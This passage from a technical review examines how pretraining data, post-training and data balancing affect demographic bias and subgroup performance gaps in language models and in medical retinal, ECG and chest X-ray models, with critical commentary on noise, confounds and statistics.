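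The link between training data and model bias may also be looser in speech translation. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation models whose training data contained more masculine than feminine forms. The models also produced more masculine forms overall, but they did not reliably give each term the gender it most often had in the data, so counts of individual word pairs would have predicted their translations poorly.

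### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

Yahia and colleagues next compared ten Pythia models of 410 million weights that differed only in their random seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, the figure used in the earlier power calculation, and StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84. In the CrowS-Pairs category for physical appearance, scores ran from 45.8% to 65.3%, a range of 19.44 points.

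That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the whole range amounts to 14 pairs. Scores vary more in small categories, but size does not fully explain the range, because disability has just 65 pairs and a range of only 12.3 points. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, so no seed was reliably the best.

To study the effect of data, they used 25 models from the DataDecide project, each with a billion weights. All had the same architecture and trained on 100 billion tokens, but each used a different recipe of data sources and filters. Five of the recipes mix two collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions.

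| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

One mixture scored higher on StereoSet than either collection alone, which Yahia and colleagues cite as evidence that mixing has irregular effects. The difference may just be noise. With one run per recipe, and if these models vary between seeds as much as the Pythia models did, two StereoSet scores need to differ by about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from noise. The 75% mixture scored only 1.6 points above pure DCLM-Baseline. The CrowS-Pairs score rose at every step, but the total rise of 3 points is also below the 3.4-point threshold from the earlier power calculation.

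Other recipes removed a source or kept only documents that a classifier rated highly.

| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, Reddit removed | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Falcon+CC web text, top 10% kept | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% kept | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by an educational-text classifier kept | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

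Removing Reddit barely changed the total scores. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions. The top-10% filter raised the StereoSet scores for both corpora, but on CrowS-Pairs it raised the score for one and lowered it for the other.

The last row is the most interesting, although Yahia and colleagues say little about it. The 7.2-point fall is about twice what seed noise would easily produce, and a milder version of the filter, which kept 10% of the documents, gave a smaller fall, to 55.4%. Educational text probably contains fewer casual remarks about groups, but it also differs in style and topic. The StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, so this isn't yet good evidence that the filter reduces stereotypes in general.

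Across all 25 recipes, the standard deviation of scores was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. If seed noise is as large here as in the Pythia models, it would account for roughly half the variance on each test. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training text. Even so, most differences between recipes are too small to attribute to the data without more runs.

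### What patching adds

The last part of the study used activation patching to find where in a model a stereotyped preference arises. It used StereoSet pairs in which the group stays the same and the description changes, such as "lazy" and "diligent" people from one country. The preference is the average difference in log-probability per token:

$$\text{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log P(\text{stereotyped}_i) - \log P(\text{anti-stereotyped}_i)\big].$$

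Yahia and colleagues ran each sentence three times. The clean run was normal. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embedding of the group word, so that the model could no longer tell which group the sentence was about. In the restored run they kept the noise but copied a single activation back from the clean run. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

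$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's activation in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, an NIE of 0.70. *BiasEdit* (2025), whose procedure the study follows, had likewise traced much of the bias in GPT-2 to the lower layers.

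About 60% of the preference remained in the corrupted run. Either the noise left some trace of the group, or the model assigned the stereotyped descriptions a higher probability whichever group they described. In the second case, much of the StereoSet score would not depend on the group.

The researchers then compared three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and alignment that follow pretraining. The pattern of NIE across layers hardly changed. They also copied activations between the two versions of each model, in both directions. Activations copied at the group word in the first layer restored the preference almost exactly as well as the model's own, with a difference in NIE of at most 0.024. The preferences themselves changed slightly. For professions, they grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 and shrank by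 9% in Llama 3.2, though the interval for Llama 3.2 included zero.

This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanism in place in these models, but it is not very surprising, because post-training barely changed the weights. The median cosine similarity between matching weight matrices was 0.987 in Llama and higher in the other two models. The models also have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones with heavier post-training.

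Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) also traces internal gender asymmetries to pretraining, specifically of the part of the model that processes images, and finds that alignment amplifies them. But *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) finds that alignment has a much larger effect on a different bias, the tendency to follow hints in a prompt, such as an answer the user seems to favour. Pretrained models almost never did this, and alignment strengthened the internal direction behind it three- to fivefold. Post-training can therefore change a model's internals considerably, even if it left these stereotypes mostly unchanged.

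Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their experiments don't fully support this. They scored the 25 recipes only by sentence probabilities, and they used patching only to compare stages of training within a model family. They never patched or probed the recipe models, so the study doesn't show whether a recipe that lowers the score also changes the mechanism. The model trained on the top 3% of educational text might encode gender as clearly as the unfiltered model and use it in the same layers, but assign lower probabilities to bluntly stereotyped sentences because its training data contained few like them. Running the same patching on both models, with several seeds of each, would help settle this.

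### From pretraining text to aligned models

Two studies of OLMo models compared what the models write with counts from their training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) searched Dolma, the pretraining text of the first OLMo 7B, for sentences that mention any of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in them. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The study then collected over 3 million responses about the same occupations from the base model and two fine-tuned versions.

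The bias score is the distance from an even split between men and women, so an occupation that appears with men 90% of the time scores 0.4.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
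| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data. The final model had the same average score as Dolma, but its imbalance was in the opposite direction, with women over-represented in most occupations. The score doesn't show this reversal because it measures only the distance from an even split. The final model still reflected stereotypes, with comparatively few women in jobs associated with men.

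*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3 7B. Each version of the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final round of reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters had been women, the final share would have been about 76%. The differences between occupations persisted.

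The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain either shift. OLMo 3's data contained 7.7% more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a surplus to explain the shift, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. The first OLMo's instruction data was 61% male. This is more balanced than Dolma, which may be why the model moved towards women, but it can't explain why the final version went past an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest that preference training contributed, because the rejected answers were more skewed towards men than the accepted ones.

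Differences in the prompts may also have caused some of the jump after the first round of fine-tuning. A base model can only continue a text, so both studies gave it an unfinished passage and gave the fine-tuned versions an instruction. This can't explain the later increases in OLMo 3, where the prompts were the same.

When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men clearly more varied in content. For women, the gain was smaller after supervised fine-tuning and not significant after the later stages. A model can therefore write about women more often while still writing less varied stories about them than about men, a difference that counting female characters would not reveal.

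## Training experiments with medical models

In medicine, the most important disparity is usually a feature-quality gap, where a classifier built on a model's features diagnoses one group of patients better than another. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* reports the most direct experiment on how pretraining data affects such gaps. Zhou and colleagues used identical methods to pretrain models separately on two collections of 904,170 retinal photographs each, one from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the other from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai.

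| Share of images | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| Patients aged 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Patients over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 46% White, 19% Asian, 9% Black, the rest mixed, other or unknown | All Chinese |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |

The researchers used two pretraining methods, neither of which needs diagnoses. One hides three quarters of each photograph and trains the model to fill in the missing parts. The other gives one network small and large crops of a photograph and trains it to match the output of a second network that receives only the large crops.

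They then adapted every model to detect diabetic retinopathy (damaged blood vessels in the retina) and diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina). They either fine-tuned all the weights or trained a linear probe on the frozen model. They compared the results across age groups of London patients.

The Shanghai models consistently did better than the London models on patients under 40 and worse on patients over 70. With a linear probe for diabetic retinopathy, for example, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher for the younger group and 0.047 lower for the older group. The Shanghai and London models performed similarly on patients aged 40 to 70, who were common in both collections.

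These are differences between the models within each age group, so they don't show which model had the smaller gap between young and old. If the London model scored 0.80 for both groups, the Shanghai model would score 0.873 for the young and 0.753 for the old, and changing the data would have created a gap of 0.12. But if the London model scored 0.70 for the young and 0.82 for the old, the Shanghai model would score 0.773 for both, and the same change would have removed a gap of 0.12.

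### Is age the cause?

The photographs in the two collections also came from different cameras, and retinopathy was about six times as common in the London collection. But a camera effect should favour the same model at every age. The test photographs came from the London hospital, which if anything should have helped the London model, yet that model did worse on young patients.

Differences in disease are harder to rule out as an explanation. The Shanghai programme screened the general community, so its model learned from far more healthy eyes. This might make the model do well on young patients, whose retinas tend to have fewer other problems, and badly on old patients, even if the ages in its training data had no direct effect.

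The $p$-values also don't account for variation between pretraining runs or in the choice of test patients, because they come from five fine-tuning seeds. A pretraining run took about 16 days on four processors.

The test set may have included few young patients. The subgroup analysis used 10,014 London photographs. If their ages matched those in the London pretraining data, about 150 showed patients under 40. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* for an earlier version of the study lists 30% of the data as the test set, which would include about 45 of those 150 photographs. The researchers may have selected more young patients than that, but with only 45 photographs, an AUROC could easily be off by 0.05. The age pattern appeared with both pretraining methods, which makes chance less likely, though both were tested on the same patients.

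### What the ethnicity and sex results cover

Zhou and colleagues conclude that sex and ethnicity had minimal impact, because the differences between models followed no consistent pattern. Individual differences could still be large. In one test for macular oedema, the Shanghai model's AUROC for White patients was 0.111 higher than the London model's, although its pretraining data contained no White patients.

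This is fair evidence that leaving an ethnic group out of a retinal model's pretraining data doesn't necessarily make the model perform worse for that group, at least if the labelled data for the later task includes the group. The labelled data here came from London's ethnically diverse population.

The comparison is much less informative about Chinese patients. The paper reports that 18.7% of the London pretraining data was Asian, "of which 0.6% were Chinese". That could mean 0.6% of all the images or 0.6% of the Asian ones. If the 10,014 evaluation photographs had the same mix, about 60 came from Chinese patients under the first reading, including about 18 in the test set. Under the second reading, about 11 did, including about 3 in the test set. The results for "Asian" patients therefore come almost entirely from people of other Asian backgrounds, and they can't show whether pretraining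 on Chinese patients helps Chinese patients.

Tests on Shanghai patients are more useful for that question. In all 12, the London models performed about as well as the Shanghai models, even though their pretraining data included very few Chinese patients. On London patients, the London models did significantly better in 3 of 12 tests, all three of which involved predicting strokes. The abstract of an earlier version, *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models*, reports a significant advantage for matching data in about a third of tasks, so these results may depend on the choice of tasks or statistics.

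The retinal study was a weak test of sex because the share of women didn't differ much between its two collections, while the share of patients under 40 differed nearly twentyfold. Even in the Shanghai collection, over a third of the images came from women. In the speech experiments by Meng and colleagues, a share of 10% to 20% was enough to close the gap between men and women. The retinal study therefore can't show what would happen if women were nearly absent.

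Zhou and colleagues suggest that age matters more than ethnicity because it changes the retina more. They found no significant differences in blood vessel measurements between ethnic groups after controlling for other factors.

### Adding synthetic young eyes

To test the effect of age more directly, the researchers trained an image generator on 200,000 photographs of Shanghai patients under 40 and used it to produce 300,000 synthetic ones. Mixing these with 604,170 of the London photographs kept the total at 904,170 and raised the share of patients under 40 from 1.5% to about 34%.

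For diabetic retinopathy, the new model did significantly better than the London model on young patients, both after fine-tuning ($p = 0.02$) and with a linear probe ($p = 0.033$). The two models performed similarly overall. The main text gives these $p$-values but not the change in AUROC, so it doesn't show how much of any age gap the synthetic images closed.

The synthetic images also introduced differences other than age, since they imitated photographs taken by Shanghai's cameras of mostly healthy Chinese patients. A useful control would replace them with 300,000 synthetic images of older Shanghai patients. If those helped young Londoners as much, something other than age would explain the improvement.

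Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* announces a retinal model trained on over 100 million photographs from more than 65 countries. Including many countries doesn't guarantee a wide range of ages, and age was the difference that consistently mattered in the twin models.

### Electrocardiograms from sicker patients

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) pretrained a separate model on each of four ECG collections and a fifth on all four combined. Pretraining moved the embeddings of two recordings from the same patient closer together and those of different patients further apart. The researchers then froze the models and trained small neural networks on their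 features to predict age and sex. The table gives averages over several test populations.

| Pretraining data | Recordings per patient | Average error in age, years | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, hospital | 8.7 | 8.19 | 0.942 |
| Vanderbilt (Tennessee), hospital | 5.6 | 8.20 | 0.942 |
| Brazil, primary care | 2.6 | 8.40 | 0.934 |
| Shanghai, primary care | 3.7 | 8.23 | 0.924 |
| All four | 4.2 | 7.86 | 0.955 |

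The two US hospitals had the sickest patients, with about a third dying within five years, compared with about 15% in Brazil. Features learned from the hospital data predicted sex better than those learned from primary-care data. For age, they were clearly better only than the Brazilian features. Khattak and colleagues suggest that diseased hearts give a model more varied signals to learn from. But the hospital patients had more recordings each, which gives this training method more pairs to compare. The datasets also differed in patients' ethnicity and in equipment.

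A better score here means the features encode more about a patient's age and sex. It doesn't show whether the features work equally well for men and women.

Pooling the four collections gave the best features when the researchers trained and tested the small networks on the same population, but the pooled model often failed when they trained the networks on Boston patients and tested them elsewhere. In Brazil, the average error in predicted age was 24.2 years, and the AUROC for predicting sex was only 0.600.

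The likely cause is the mix of recordings in each batch, the small set of examples that a model processes at each training step. If a batch mixes recordings from Boston and Brazil, the model can tell many patients apart by their recording equipment without learning anything about their hearts. When the researchers drew each batch from a single collection, the age error in Brazil fell to 8.0 years and the AUROC for sex rose to 0.935. In Shanghai, the AUROC for detecting a weakly pumping heart rose from 0.581 to 0.965.

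The pooled model's features differed far more by recording device than by ethnicity. On a measure of how far apart groups lie, the two recording devices used in Brazil scored 0.873, and ethnic groups in Boston scored 0.007. The researchers calculated these scores after compressing the features to two dimensions, so a probe on the full features might still detect ethnicity.

Drawing each batch from a single collection made the features more reliable in new places but didn't clearly change the gap between the sexes. When the researchers predicted death within five years separately for men and women, they found no consistent difference between the two ways of forming batches.

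### Balancing race in chest X-rays

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of racially balancing pretraining data. They continued pretraining general image models on either 180,300 MIMIC chest X-rays or a subset with 5,576 from each of five racial categories. They then trained classifiers for 13 findings on the frozen features. Using three pretraining methods and two model sizes for each finding gave 78 comparisons between the original and balanced data.

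Balancing didn't significantly change the racial gap in AUROC in any of them. The racial gap in false alarms changed significantly in 15, growing in 7 and shrinking in 8. But the balanced set was only about 15% as large as the original, so the loss of data may have cancelled out some benefit.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained the same classifiers on features from a network with random weights. Within hospitals, the median racial gap in false alarm rates was 9.3 percentage points with this network, compared with 8.9 points after pretraining on the original data and 9.6 points after pretraining on the balanced data. A gap of this size can therefore arise without pretraining, perhaps from differences between the patients or in the data used to train the classifiers.

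Much of the disparity between groups seems to come from using one cut-off for everyone. Among MIMIC patients under 40, classifiers built on public models typically raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients. They also detected 50% of true cases among Hispanic patients, compared with 70% among White patients. The classifiers tended to give Hispanic patients lower scores whether or not they had the condition, so the shared cut-off was stricter for them. The researchers suggest checking each group's cut-off before retraining a model, though they didn't test whether changing it helps.

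There was no significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital, but the tests could easily have missed a moderate one. In MIMIC, a gap typically had to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of 117 classifiers, and changing the cut-off can't remove those differences. The age result fits the retinal study, where the age mix of the pretraining data affected AUROC.

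### Synthetic X-rays for every group

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) generated new X-rays to balance the groups instead of discarding existing ones. They trained an image generator on MIMIC X-rays, along with the radiologists' conclusions and each patient's age, sex and race. They then requested eight new X-rays from each conclusion, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and kept 565,154 images.

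The researchers kept a synthetic X-ray only if existing classifiers recognised the requested sex, race and approximate age. Nearly all the rejected images failed on race. Because the filter favours images in which a classifier can easily identify race, race may be easier to identify from the synthetic X-rays than from real ones.

The researchers pretrained a disease classifier on the synthetic images, then fine-tuned it on about 66,000 real X-rays from MIMIC. The baseline used the same real X-rays but started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The table compares the two models. The gap is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst subgroups.

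| Test data | Subgroups | Overall AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Sex and race | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| MIMIC | Sex and age | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.110 → 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.051 → 0.038 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.114 → 0.085 |
| NIH | Sex and age | 0.661 → 0.726 | 0.210 → 0.168 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.721 → 0.781 | 0.295 → 0.315 |

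Across these six comparisons, AUROC improved for 47 of 48 subgroups and didn't change significantly for the other, Asian women in MIMIC. But the gaps between subgroups hardly changed on MIMIC, the source of the training images. Gaps narrowed on CheXpert and NIH and widened on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The confidence intervals before and after overlap in every row, so the changes in the gaps are uncertain.

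Gaps in underdiagnosis fell in all six comparisons. In MIMIC, for example, the gap between subgroups defined by sex and race fell from 26.0 to 21.0 percentage points.

The experiment can't show that balance caused any of these gains, because synthetic pretraining also gave the classifier more than eight times as many chest X-rays to learn from. Moroianu and colleagues didn't compare it with a classifier pretrained on the same number of synthetic images with MIMIC's original mix of patients, which would have been a fair test of balance.

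### Which ages to fine-tune on

Hospitals that adapt an existing model often have few labelled images, so they need to know whose images to collect. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on images from patients under 60, from patients aged 60 or over, or from a mixture of the two. The three training sets always had the same number of patients with the condition and the same number without it.

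One task was to detect an enlarged heart in PadChest X-rays. The researchers kept the number of negative cases at 5,000 and raised the number of positive cases from 100 to 500. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks patients with the condition above the rest. The table shows results for EVA-X, a model specialised in chest X-rays. The scores for older patients are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

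| Positive cases | Under 60 only | 60 and over only | Mixed ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive cases, training on older patients worked best and training on a mix of ages worked worst. With 500, neither single-age set was significantly better than the mix.

The general image model DINOv3 showed the opposite trend to EVA-X on the same task. As the number of positive cases increased, data from older patients became relatively more useful. The same happened with both models tested on a second task, detecting diabetic retinopathy. With 100 positive cases, the specialised retinal model scored 0.679 after training on older patients and 0.736 after training on the mixture. With 400, it scored 0.828 and 0.827.

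All four shifts between younger and older training data remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But the statistics account only for the choice of test patients and not for differences between training runs, so the mixture's poor initial results on X-rays may be partly due to an unlucky run. Adding positive cases also raised their share of the X-ray training set from 2% to 9%, and this higher share could affect the results separately from the number of cases. The study is reasonable evidence that no fixed rule determines the best age mix, but it only weakly supports any particular mix.

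### A smaller gap or better results for every group

On PadChest, synthetic pretraining improved AUROC for all eight subgroups by sex and age, but the gap between the best and worst subgroups grew from 0.295 to 0.315. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore have meant a less accurate classifier for every subgroup.

A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls "levelling down". *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) shows how easy this is using coin tosses. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of adults and 80% of children. Replacing a quarter of the adults' predictions with coin tosses lowers their accuracy to 80%, which closes the gap without improving any child's diagnosis.

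*FairGen* (2026), another study of synthetic medical images, reports a gap that narrowed more usefully, because the weaker group improved and the stronger group didn't lose accuracy. In that comparison, men were the weaker group, and their score rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

Models with larger gaps between groups can still perform better overall. *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) compared six foundation models and found that those pretrained on medical images performed better overall but less evenly across subgroups. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* reports a similar result for RayDINO, a chest X-ray model. Whether the classifier was trained and tested on the same sex affected RayDINO's results more than those of two rival models. But when the classifiers were trained on women and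 tested on men, RayDINO's AUROC was still 0.011 higher than one rival's on NIH and 0.025 higher than the other's on CheXpert.

In the twin retinal models, replacing London data with Shanghai data helped young patients and harmed old ones. If the old patients had better results to begin with, the swap would narrow the gap between the two groups but make the model less accurate for old patients. To distinguish this from a real improvement, researchers need to report each group's results before and after the change, as well as the gap.

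The gap still matters when patients compete for the same resource. Suppose a hospital can offer follow-up scans only to the 100 patients with the highest scores. A new model might rank both men and women more accurately but improve much more for men. More sick men would then reach the top 100, and they could displace sick women who would have been scanned under the old model.
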